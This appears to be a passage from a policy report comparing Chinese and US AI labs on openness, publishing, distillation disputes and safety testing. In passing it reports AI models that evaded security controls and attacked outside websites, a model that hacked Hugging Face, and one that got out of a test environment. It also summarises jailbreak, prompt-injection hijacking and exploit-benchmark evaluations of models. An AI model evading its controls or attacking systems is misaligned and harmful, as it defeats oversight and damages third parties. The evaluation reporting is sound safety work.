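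Writing in Chinese would not keep a method from American labs either. US companies rely heavily on researchers from China, who could read the paper, and everyone else could use translation software. A lab that wanted to protect a method would not publish it. DeepSeek's decision to describe GRPO at all is therefore better evidence of its attitude to competitors than its choice of language is.

Foreign readers miss more because of language than Chinese readers do. Chinese AI researchers need English to follow their field, so they can usually read both literatures, while few American researchers need Chinese. Chinese companies and officials often address a domestic audience in Chinese, and English versions may be incomplete or late. DeepSeek put its invitation to organisations with about 2,000 GPUs in the Chinese announcement of V4.1 Flash. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, talked about building AGI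 in interviews with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, which most foreigners know only through translations.

A reader who relies on the English technical reports will therefore learn a lot about how DeepSeek trains a model and much less about why. In this case, the Chinese interviews also count against the conclusion some people draw from the English papers. Liang's stated interest in AGI is more direct evidence of his aims than the wording of a report on training methods, though it doesn't show that he wants to reach AGI first.

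### Pressure to publish at home

Chinese researchers' reasons for publishing abroad can also change. On 23 March 2026, NeurIPS released that year's conference handbook, which linked to a broad US government database of sanctioned organisations. The handbook implied that NeurIPS would refuse papers from any organisation in the database, which included large Chinese companies.

The China Computer Federation opposed the policy two days later and asked Chinese researchers not to submit or review papers for NeurIPS, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The Chinese Association of Automation joined the boycott, and CAST accused NeurIPS of "injecting political hegemony into academic exchange", according to The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026). At least six scholars said publicly that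 they had declined to serve as area chairs, who oversee paper reviews, according to *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*.

The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) announced in its *Statement* (2026) on 27 March that it had stopped taking applications for funding to attend NeurIPS 2026 and was redirecting the money to domestic conferences, or to international ones that "respect the rights and interests of Chinese scholars". It would also stop recognising NeurIPS 2026 papers as representative achievements in applications for its own projects, but would still recognise their academic influence if the relevant Chinese societies had evaluated them fairly.

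NeurIPS reversed course the same day. It blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers for the link, which covered many more restrictions than the conference had to follow. NeurIPS apologised on its *2026 Conference* page (2026) and welcomed submissions "from all compliant institutions and individuals". CAST kept its measures in place. One Chinese scientist told The Wire China that many of his peers had decided not to submit because they feared a NeurIPS paper would now look politically incorrect and harm their careers. He also said that CAST and other national bodies had asked the organisers of domestic conferences how to make those conferences more competitive. Lijun Wu, a Chinese scientist on the NeurIPS organising committee, wrote on the social network Xiaohongshu, "We cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others."

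The boycott was only partial. In late November the organising committee still included people from Peking University and the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group. The dispute added to a longer separation. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications and found that US–Chinese partnerships in AI research had peaked in 2019. American researchers blame the decline on visa restrictions and the memory of the China Initiative, a US programme against economic espionage that ended up mainly targeting scholars of Chinese heritage. Some now worry even about giving a talk at a Chinese university.

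There is less evidence that China restricts the travel of its AI researchers. In March 2026, ThreatCluster's *China's AI Talent Exodus Sparks Boycott of US Conference Amid Sanctions Dispute*, an automated news summary, mentioned reports that Beijing had stopped the founders of the AI startup Manus from leaving the country while Meta was trying to buy the company. If the reports are right, the restriction concerned the sale of a business and tells us little about whether scientists can travel to present papers. A month later, ICLR counted 1,804 participants from China, second only to the United States, although some may have attended online.

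NeurIPS 2026 opens in Sydney on 6 December. If Chinese authors have a smaller share of the papers than in 2025, the sanctions dispute could explain the drop, even if Chinese labs' plans for AGI haven't changed.

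## How open are US frontier developers by comparison?

Competitors can learn from DeepSeek by downloading its best model and reading how the lab built it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google allow neither for their best models, while Meta and xAI publish the weights of models that are no longer their best.

| Developer | Best model | Open-weight models | What it publishes about its methods |
|---|---|---|---|
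| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, private | gpt-oss (August 2025) | Mostly test results and safety measures |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5, private | None | Much safety research, little on training |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon, private | Gemma | Reports on Gemma; reportedly delays strategic papers |
| Meta | Muse Wonder Full, private | Muse Glimmer, Muse Spark Open (both 2026) | A detailed paper on Llama 3 in 2024, less since |
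| xAI | Current Grok models, private | Grok 2.5 (August 2025) | Very little |
| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash, public | Same model | Detailed technical reports |

The private models in the table are among the strongest in the world. On the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, Muse Wonder Full 56, and GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon 53 each, according to Free Press Journal's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) shows that on 1 September the top four models on the index were closed and the next four were open.

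### What US labs let people download

OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. Its last similar release was in 2019, according to *OpenAI's open-source models available on IBM watsonx.ai* (Ruiz and Patel). The larger model has 116.8 billion parameters and runs on one data-centre GPU. The smaller one runs on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. Both have the Apache 2.0 licence.

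The Vanguard's *OpenAI GPT OSS Open Model Release Marks Major Shift* puts the larger gpt-oss model about level with o4-mini, a compact reasoning model that OpenAI had launched four months earlier. OpenAI already sold a stronger model, o3, and launched GPT-5 two days after gpt-oss. Users of gpt-oss therefore got a model close to one of OpenAI's cheaper products but well short of its best. OpenAI's list of releases doesn't describe any of the language models it launched between late September and the end of October 2026 as open-weight.

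Google uses research from Gemini to build Gemma, a family of small open-weight models. The largest version of Gemma 3, from March 2025, has 27 billion parameters, about 4% as many as DeepSeek-R1. xAI has released larger models, but late. In August 2025, a month after launching Grok 4, it published the weights of Grok 2.5, which its founder Elon Musk described as the company's best model of 2024.

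For much of 2026, the largest American open models came from other companies. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026) summarises figures that Hugging Face collected from January to July. The largest new Chinese open model each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters. In five of the seven months, the largest original American one had fewer than 130 billion. In the other two, it was Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 561 billion, and Inkling, from the startup Thinking Machines Lab, with 952 billion. Most US open releases above 100 billion parameters were adaptations of Chinese models, much like Nvidia's later conversion of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

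Nvidia earns most of its money from chips, so it has less to lose by giving a model away than OpenAI or Anthropic, which sell access to theirs. Hugging Face thinks Nvidia's models serve partly to show what its chips can do.

American open releases are usually no more complete than Chinese ones. In August 2026 Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Earlier OLMo models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) did meet the definition. In November 2025 Ai2 published the training data, code and intermediate versions of Olmo 3, but the largest version had only 32 billion parameters. An outsider can learn more about reproducing a model from Olmo 3 than from DeepSeek V4, but Olmo 3 is much weaker.

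### Meta's path from Llama to Muse

Until 2025, Meta was the main exception among the large US developers. In July 2024 it published the weights of its largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, and a paper that disclosed more than DeepSeek later did for V4. Meta reported training the model on about 15.6 trillion tokens, roughly half of them general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in languages other than English. It also reported that training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations on up to 16,000 GPUs.

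Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said at the time that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue because the company didn't make its money by selling access to models. A year later he wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. By then Meta had reorganised its AI work as Meta Superintelligence Labs, which launched its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without releasing its weights.

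Meta returned to open weights in August with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a personal computer. It released the model under the Apache 2.0 licence (Davison, 2026, *Meta launches open AI model*). Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model* reports that Zuckerberg also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then Meta's top model, and argued that a small number of companies should not control superintelligence.

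Meta kept that promise on 15 October, but by then Muse Spark 1.2 was no longer its top model. Three days earlier, it had launched Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which it called its most capable models (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). It sells Muse Wonder through an API for $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Only subscribers to its coding product can use the stronger Muse Wonder Full, Free Press Journal reported.

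The open version of Muse Spark 1.2 has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them at a time. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the whole model fits on two high-end Mac desktops. Meta gave the model extra safety training and reported that it met the conditions for release under Meta's own safety framework. Meta also released software for running the model efficiently, and developers can fine-tune it with existing tools, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026).

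The licence for Muse Spark Open is less generous than DeepSeek's. Many developers can use the model for free, but Meta attached "limited commercial terms", which makes the licence more like Moonshot's. Open releases could now hurt Meta's API business, which it didn't have when Zuckerberg defended Llama in 2024.

### Why US labs stopped describing their methods

American labs used to publish much more about how they built their models. In 2017 Google researchers published a paper describing the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. In 2020 OpenAI disclosed the size of GPT-3, 175 billion parameters, and the mix of text it was trained on.

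OpenAI broke with this practice in March 2023, when it withheld GPT-4's architecture, size, hardware, computing power, training data and training method from its technical report on the model. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason then, although he expected safety to matter more later. He also said OpenAI had been wrong to share its work so openly, because AGI would eventually be too powerful to give away. In Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (October 2023), Rishi Bommasani of Stanford named OpenAI as an example of a wider decline in transparency.

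Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, tightened its rules more gradually. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with current and former researchers, that the lab was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and that researchers had to persuade more colleagues before they could publish. The researchers said the lab was reluctant to help competitors or make Gemini look bad. One could not imagine Google publishing the transformer paper now. A six-month delay is much milder than OpenAI's silence about GPT-4, since competitors can eventually read the paper.

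In *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023), Anthropic said that it generally doesn't publish research that makes AI systems more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up AI progress. It does publish a good deal of safety research, including work on interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model.

### Safety or competition?

A lab can keep its weights and methods private for safety or competitive reasons, so the decision alone doesn't reveal the motive. The kind of information a lab withholds is slightly better evidence of its motive.

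A lab worried about misuse has good reason to keep its weights private, since users can remove the safeguards and the lab can't recall the copies. OpenAI tested this risk before releasing gpt-oss by fine-tuning the model for dangerous biological and cybersecurity tasks to see how far a malicious user could get. Misuse is a poorer explanation for hiding the number of parameters in GPT-4 or the number of GPUs used to train it, because those numbers would be of little use to a criminal, while Google could have used them to plan its next model.

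Anthropic's argument would apply to such details, because anything that helps other labs build stronger models speeds up the field. But withholding them is hard to distinguish from racing. Under Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition, a racing lab tries to slow its competitors, and withholding a useful method slows them whatever the lab intends.

A lab's willingness to delay its own products would be better evidence. Anthropic has said it had a version of Claude in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. That fits its stated aim, but by October 2026 Anthropic was selling the highest-scoring model on Artificial Analysis' index, so secrecy about its methods now also protects a commercial lead.

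Closed models can also make defence harder. Hindustan Times' *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched* reports that after a rogue OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face defended itself with a Chinese open-weight model because closed models restrict cybersecurity work. Attackers can use open models too, so this doesn't refute the safety case for closed weights.

If labs that aren't racing often keep their models closed for safety reasons, then secrecy is poor evidence that an American lab is racing. Openness is then also weaker evidence that a Chinese lab isn't racing.

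### The dispute over distillation

Competitors can still distill a closed model through its API. OpenAI made this harder in September 2024 by hiding the full reasoning of its o1 model from users, citing competitive advantage as one factor. DeepSeek let users read R1's reasoning, and OpenAI later did the same with gpt-oss.

The most detailed public accusation came on 23 February 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic says the three companies broke its terms of service and its restrictions on where people may use Claude.

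VPN Central's *Anthropic Exposes Chinese AI Labs' Claude Distillation Attacks with 16M+ Exchanges* attributes 13 million of the alleged exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and just over 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's exchanges supposedly concentrated on reasoning and ways around censorship, and Moonshot's on tool use and computer vision. MiniMax reportedly switched to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of its release.

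Anthropic based the attribution on matching IP addresses, payment patterns and information that pointed to particular researchers. This evidence could be strong, but only Anthropic has the full records. The accounts went through resellers and mixed distillation with ordinary requests, so it is harder to tell how many of the exchanges ended up in training data.

If each of the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 300 million tokens, about 0.001% of the 32 trillion on which DeepSeek pre-trained V4. But post-training needs far less data. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distil R1 into its smaller models. The exchanges attributed to DeepSeek come to less than a fifth of that number, while those attributed to MiniMax come to about sixteen times as many. If the accusation is true, the exchanges could have had a large effect on MiniMax's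 models and probably a smaller one on DeepSeek's, although even a few exchanges can be valuable if a lab uses the stronger model to mark its own model's answers.

DeepSeek denied in its Nature paper that R1 learned by copying other models' reasoning. The denial came five months before Anthropic's accusation and concerned an older model, so it doesn't answer the newer claim.

Others dispute how serious the conduct is. Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" but objects to how the Chinese labs allegedly got the material. Fortune (2026), reporting on the accusation, asked where standard industry practice begins. American labs have also trained on material without its owners' consent. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had taken from pirate libraries.

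Zuckerberg defended distillation in August 2026 and complained that American labs face restrictions on training data that foreign labs avoid. Meta has an interest here, since rules against distillation could limit how it uses other companies' models. Anthropic has an interest in such rules because it sells the answers that a competitor would copy.

An American company that wants to distil DeepSeek's models can download the weights, generate as many answers as its hardware allows and train on them under the MIT licence, all without fake accounts. But if Chinese labs do rely heavily on Claude, some of what they release is knowledge that Anthropic paid to develop. They would then give up less by publishing it than by publishing their own discoveries. One would expect this of a fast follower, a developer that reaches a capability soon after the leader by learning partly from the leader's work.

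### What the Foundation Model Transparency Index counts

Researchers at Stanford and other US universities compare companies' disclosures in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The newest edition, from December 2025, is the first to include Chinese companies. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, and the average score was about 41 out of 100.

The table's scores come from AIgazine, except xAI's, which comes from Wan and colleagues. The models are those named in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

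| Company | Model | Weights | Score | Who prepared the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Public | 95 | IBM |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Private | 46 | Index team |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Private | 41 | Google |
| OpenAI | o3 | Private | 35 | OpenAI |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Public | 32 | Index team |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Public | 31 | Meta |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Public | 26 | Index team |
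| xAI | Grok 3 | Private | 14 | Index team |

DeepSeek scored 14 points lower than Anthropic, even though anyone can download R1's weights and Anthropic does not publish Claude's. This is because publishing weights satisfies only one of the 100 indicators.

Wan and colleagues divide the indicators into three groups:

- 34 cover what goes into a model, including the sources of its training data, the pay of the people who prepared it, and the energy and water that training consumed;
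- 30 cover the model itself, including its architecture, its weights, tests of its risks and measures against theft;
- 36 cover what happens after release, including who uses the model, which uses the company forbids and how it protects whistleblowers.

A lab such as DeepSeek discloses most about architecture and training methods, which carry few points. Eight indicators cover these subjects and open weights: four for basic information about the model, such as its architecture and any teacher model, three for the training stages, their objectives and the code, and one for open weights. Twenty indicators cover data, the subject on which Chinese labs disclose least. An open-weight developer can also lose many points after release if it says little about its users or its policies. It doesn't have to track every downloaded copy, because several of the usage indicators cover only the channels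 for which it has data.

IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can release open weights and also disclose broadly. Wan and colleagues found that IBM and another open-weight developer, the Israeli company AI21 Labs, averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Both Chinese companies and most American ones disclosed nothing about their environmental impact. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba, published no figures for energy, carbon emissions or water.

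Small differences in the scores mean little. Seven companies prepared their own reports, which let them disclose new information and point the researchers to it, and they averaged 54. The other six, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Anthropic, averaged 25. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that companies score considerably higher when they put more effort into the process. DeepSeek's one-point lead over Meta may therefore understate the difference between them, since Meta prepared its own report and DeepSeek did not.

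The fall in scores since 2024 is also hard to interpret, because the researchers changed the indicators and made several of them stricter. Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14 and Anthropic 5. Some companies did stop publishing certain information. AI21 Labs, for example, reported its computing power and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

The index is more useful to a regulator or a customer than to someone judging whether a lab is racing. A company could raise its score by disclosing its water use or its whistleblower policy, neither of which would help a competitor build a better model. DeepSeek earned only one point for releasing R1's weights, which competitors could start using the same day.

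## What do Chinese labs disclose about the risks of their models?

The best-known Chinese labs have published far more about how they train their models than about whether those models could be dangerous, for example by helping a criminal break into a hospital's computers. Much of what outsiders know about the risks comes from governments and competitors that ran their own tests.

### What the companies report

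When OpenAI or Anthropic launches a major model, it usually publishes a system card, a document describing the model's safety tests. The company typically checks whether the model could help with hacking or biological weapons, and compares the results with thresholds it set beforehand. Crossing a threshold is supposed to trigger stronger protections. OpenAI did something similar for its open-weight gpt-oss, and reported that even a version fine-tuned for misuse stayed below the "High" level in its safety framework. Readers can see what OpenAI tested for and which threshold it used, even if they doubt the tests themselves.

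Z.ai disclosed less about risks when it released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. It published coding results and called GLM-5.2 the strongest open model on standard coding tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, looked for Z.ai's own results on hacking ability, resistance to manipulation and safeguards against misuse, but its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) lists none.

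DeepSeek disclosed more about R1 after Nature's reviewers asked it to. It rated the model's own safety as moderate, and better when combined with the filter on DeepSeek's online service. That filter doesn't come with the weights.

Moonshot went further in October 2026, when its launch post for Kimi K3.1 Pro described how the company measured and then reduced the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). Andreas Maier (2026), in the newsletter *Andreas' AI Morning Read*, called this account frank and unusual for a model launch. Moonshot also set itself something close to a risk threshold. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, it aims not to publish weights that would push "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" further.

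This limit rises whenever another company builds a better hacking model. Moonshot could therefore publish a more dangerous model every year without breaking its promise, as long as another company's model was even more dangerous. If that company keeps its model closed, it can screen requests and ban users, so an open model that is only slightly weaker could give attackers capabilities they couldn't get before.

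Companies can also report safety incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed incidents in the summer of 2026 in which their models evaded security controls and attacked outside websites. The journalists Ding and Anderson mention that Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) but did not try to break into other companies' systems. Because this happened at the institute, it doesn't show whether Moonshot would report an incident on its own premises.

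The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. Its reviewers rely on public documents and a voluntary company survey. In the December 2025 edition, no company got better than a C+, and DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba each got a D or lower. A lab that tests carefully but publishes nothing would do badly. Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, has run benchmarks on Chinese and Western developers' models to measure dangerous abilities and safeguards. A secretive lab can do well on these benchmarks, but they can't show whether its managers would delay a launch over a bad result.

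### Why the stakes differ for open weights

The safeguards on a hosted model can include trained refusals and separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Someone who downloads the weights gets only the refusals, and can remove them. CAISI's testers only reworded their requests and did not modify the weights, so CAISI treats its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

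Time also matters more as open models catch up with closed ones in hacking ability. UK AISI estimated in 2026 that they were four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, quotes the institute's conclusion that defenders have only "a short window to prepare". After that, attackers may have the same abilities without the safeguards, and the developer can't recall an open model once it is released. In October 2026, the security firm CrowdStrike said that hackers had already used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

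Moonshot argues that open weights also help defenders, by letting more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

Open weights also make outside testing easier. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, ran it on its own servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's benchmark results to check its set-up. It didn't need Z.ai's permission or have to trust that Z.ai was giving it the same model as everyone else. But CAISI needed versions of the American models with the outer safeguards switched off to measure their full abilities, and the public can't get those versions.

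### How well GLM-5.2's safeguards worked

CAISI wrote 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks and gave them to GLM-5.2, first as written and then with the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so an attacker who got past a refusal might still have learned little.

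The model behaved differently when the task didn't sound malicious. CAISI gave it ten exploit-development tasks, each allowing up to 300 turns, and it never refused. With so few tasks, a model that usually refused a quarter of them would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of refusing none. But attackers can easily avoid a safeguard that works only when they announce their intentions. A stricter one would also hinder security researchers, who write exploits to prove that a flaw is serious.

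GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions about biology less often than other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones. CAISI checked whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better at resisting hijacking. An AI agent that reads someone's email may find an attacker's instructions in a message, and a badly protected agent will follow them. CAISI planted such instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents, using whichever of 31 public attacks worked best on each model. None of the 31 hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI also used an automated system to develop new attacks, and GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open models but not for as long as the closed American ones.

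CAISI tested Claude and GPT models with their outer filters on and the Chinese models without any, because people who run the weights themselves would have none. This makes the comparison fair for someone choosing between a downloaded GLM-5.2 and a hosted Claude, but less fair as a judgement of Z.ai's and Anthropic's safety work. CAISI did not test Z.ai's own API, which may have had better protection.

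### How dangerous the models are

Weak safeguards matter more on a capable model. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. They also tested it on a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours.

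| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited for full control | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Furthest step in the network attack, average | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench without once taking full control of the program, because the benchmark gives credit for intermediate stages such as making the program crash. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of attack. It completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone gave it initial access. Real networks are harder to attack,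 since the simulated one had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a way through that was built in deliberately.

The tests were preliminary. The institutes first published their results before Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, and they ran only a selection of tests because of how the model was hosted. Small differences in the scores may mean little, since CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 from the same month gave that model 21.4% on ExploitBench instead of 24%.

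CAISI combines results from different tests with a method borrowed from school examinations. It assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then finds the values that best fit all the results, and rescales them so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model rated 400 points higher solves it about 91% of the time (odds of 10 to 1). On this scale, GLM-5.2 had about the same hacking ability as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. Kimi K3's rating is less certain because it is based only on ExploitBench.

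Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open model, in August, and Anthropic tested it on the same Chrome flaws. It produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests, but never got past Claude's.

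### How far to trust the testers

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers think open Chinese models are unsafe. But its claim about GLM-5.3's ability has some support from CAISI, which examined the model separately in September and found it to be the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

CAISI is not neutral either, since it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces US export controls on chips. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and notes that CAISI found a widening gap between American and Chinese models while Artificial Analysis' index showed a fairly steady one. CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek listed censorship among the risks next to security flaws, although repeating Beijing's line on Taiwan and helping hackers are different problems. Some people also use CAISI's results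 for openly hostile purposes. A contributor to Just Security who wants the United States to "degrade China's AI developers" points out that CAISI found a DeepSeek model willing to assist with every hacking and scam request CAISI gave it.

CAISI published favourable findings about GLM-5.2 too, which is some reassurance that it doesn't only publish results that make Chinese models look bad. Because the weights are public, Z.ai or anyone else with enough GPUs can repeat the ExploitBench runs, but they can't repeat the refusal tests exactly, since CAISI keeps those questions private.

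American safeguards can be broken too, despite Anthropic's findings in this one comparison. The UK government, summarising two years of UK AISI's work, said that the safeguards of every system the institute had tested could be bypassed in some way, though protections were improving and varied between companies.

### The change in late 2026

In July 2026, analysts saw little sign that Chinese labs or officials were holding models back over such risks. One contributor to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* said GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both seemed to have come out without close official scrutiny. Mark Witzke, who studies US–China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, expected this to change, telling Shen (2026) that China might decide such models are too dangerous to release, especially in open form.

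Over the next four months, several companies became more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing GLM-5.3's weights. Moonshot filtered Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data and removed hacking material from its reinforcement learning environments. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. That month, its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models would become capable enough at hacking, and soon at biology, to do real harm. Alibaba's closed flagship, Qwen4-Max, reportedly has weaker offensive abilities as well.

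Most of this information comes from the companies themselves or from press reports. Outsiders have tested GLM-5.3, and Anthropic's results suggest that Z.ai's review did not lead to strong safeguards. The warnings may still have helped, because fixing a flaw protects an organisation from every model that could exploit it.

Moonshot reported that reducing Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability doubled the model's failure rate on an internal test, from 9.5% to 19%. Nobody had independently verified these figures when the model launched. Moonshot also said the reduced model was still better at hacking than Kimi K3, so the cuts slowed the growth of this ability from one model to the next but did not reverse it. Outsiders can now test the published model, but they would also need the unreduced version to confirm how much ability Moonshot removed.

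Removing data is also only a partial fix. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, called it "a good balance between cost and effectiveness" but said no method could remove all the risk. An attacker with enough skill and computing power could train some of the missing knowledge back in.

Ding and Anderson link the changes to the draft export rules on AI hacking tools that Beijing proposed in October. The timing fits Tencent and Alibaba better than Z.ai and Moonshot. Z.ai did its review in August, before the draft. Moonshot announced its cuts about a week after the draft, which is hardly enough time to filter the data, train a model this large and test it. But Moonshot may have anticipated the rules. Reuters had reported in July that regulators were considering restrictions on the most advanced models, and according to ChinaTalk, developers are in regular informal contact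 with officials.

### What this says about priorities

Moonshot's behaviour changed within a few months. UK AISI and CAISI reported on 23 July that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, but Moonshot still published the weights. By October, the company was willing to give up some performance to reduce the risk. The sacrifice was fairly small, because Moonshot kept the general coding skills that most customers pay for. Keeping a finished flagship closed would be a bigger sacrifice for an open lab, but even that would not clearly show concern about risk. Alibaba's decision to withhold Qwen4-Max, for example, keeps the weights away from hackers but also protects its subscription revenue.

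How much a lab publishes about safety is a poor measure of how much it tests. Z.ai, for example, reported no results on safeguards or hijacking for GLM-5.2, yet the model refused most openly malicious requests and resisted all the public hijacking attacks. A model is unlikely to behave this way unless its developer has worked on these behaviors, although GLM-5.2 could have learned some of its refusals by training on other models' answers.

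Chinese law also requires some testing that the public never sees. Companies must put a chatbot through a security assessment and register it with the authorities before they offer it to the Chinese public. This process focuses heavily on political content, and ChinaTalk's contributor thought the government was not monitoring new models for hacking or biological abilities. A large safety team at a lab could therefore spend much of its time on what the model says about the Communist Party.

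Labs may have reasons not to publish even the test results that matter most to foreigners. A high score for hacking would help criminals choose which model to download, and under the draft export rules it could also attract Chinese regulators' attention. Until someone downloads the model and tries it, outsiders can hardly distinguish a lab that withholds its results from one that doesn't test.

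## Why do the companies give their models away?

A company that publishes a model lets other companies sell it. MWS Cloud, for example, can rent out DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in Russia without paying DeepSeek. Chinese founders have explained why they accept this, although some have changed their explanations.

### What the founders say

Liang Wenfeng gave an interview to a 36Kr publication in July 2024, six months before DeepSeek released R1. In the English translation, ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he says that open source and publishing papers "do not cost us anything". He argued that secrecy gives a company only a temporary lead, since OpenAI's had not stopped others from catching up. He said DeepSeek was protected by having a team that had learned how to innovate, which a rival would need time and money to copy. He also called open source more of a cultural choice than a commercial one, because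 researchers like to see others build on their work and the company earns respect. When the interviewer asked whether DeepSeek would later close its models, as OpenAI had, he said it would not.

In July 2026 a transcript of Liang's four-hour meeting with investors leaked. DeepSeek has not confirmed that it is genuine, but the state-owned outlet Yicai reported on it. According to 凤凰网's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026), Liang told the investors that open source was a way of leaving some profit to others, and that anyone who tried to keep the gains from AI for themselves would fail. This is hard to reconcile with his claim two years earlier that openness cost nothing. In 2024 DeepSeek had no backer except Liang's own hedge fund and had hardly thought about making money, but by 2026 it was asking outsiders to invest.

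Liang also said he wasn't worried about competitors running DeepSeek's models. He argued that startups often lack the money or the will to do frontier research, while large companies have the money but struggle to organise the work, so a company of DeepSeek's size is in the best position. There is some reason to doubt this, because Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* reports that DeepSeek took outside money, after refusing it for years, amid growing pressure from a large company, ByteDance, and two well-funded startups, Moonshot and Z.ai.

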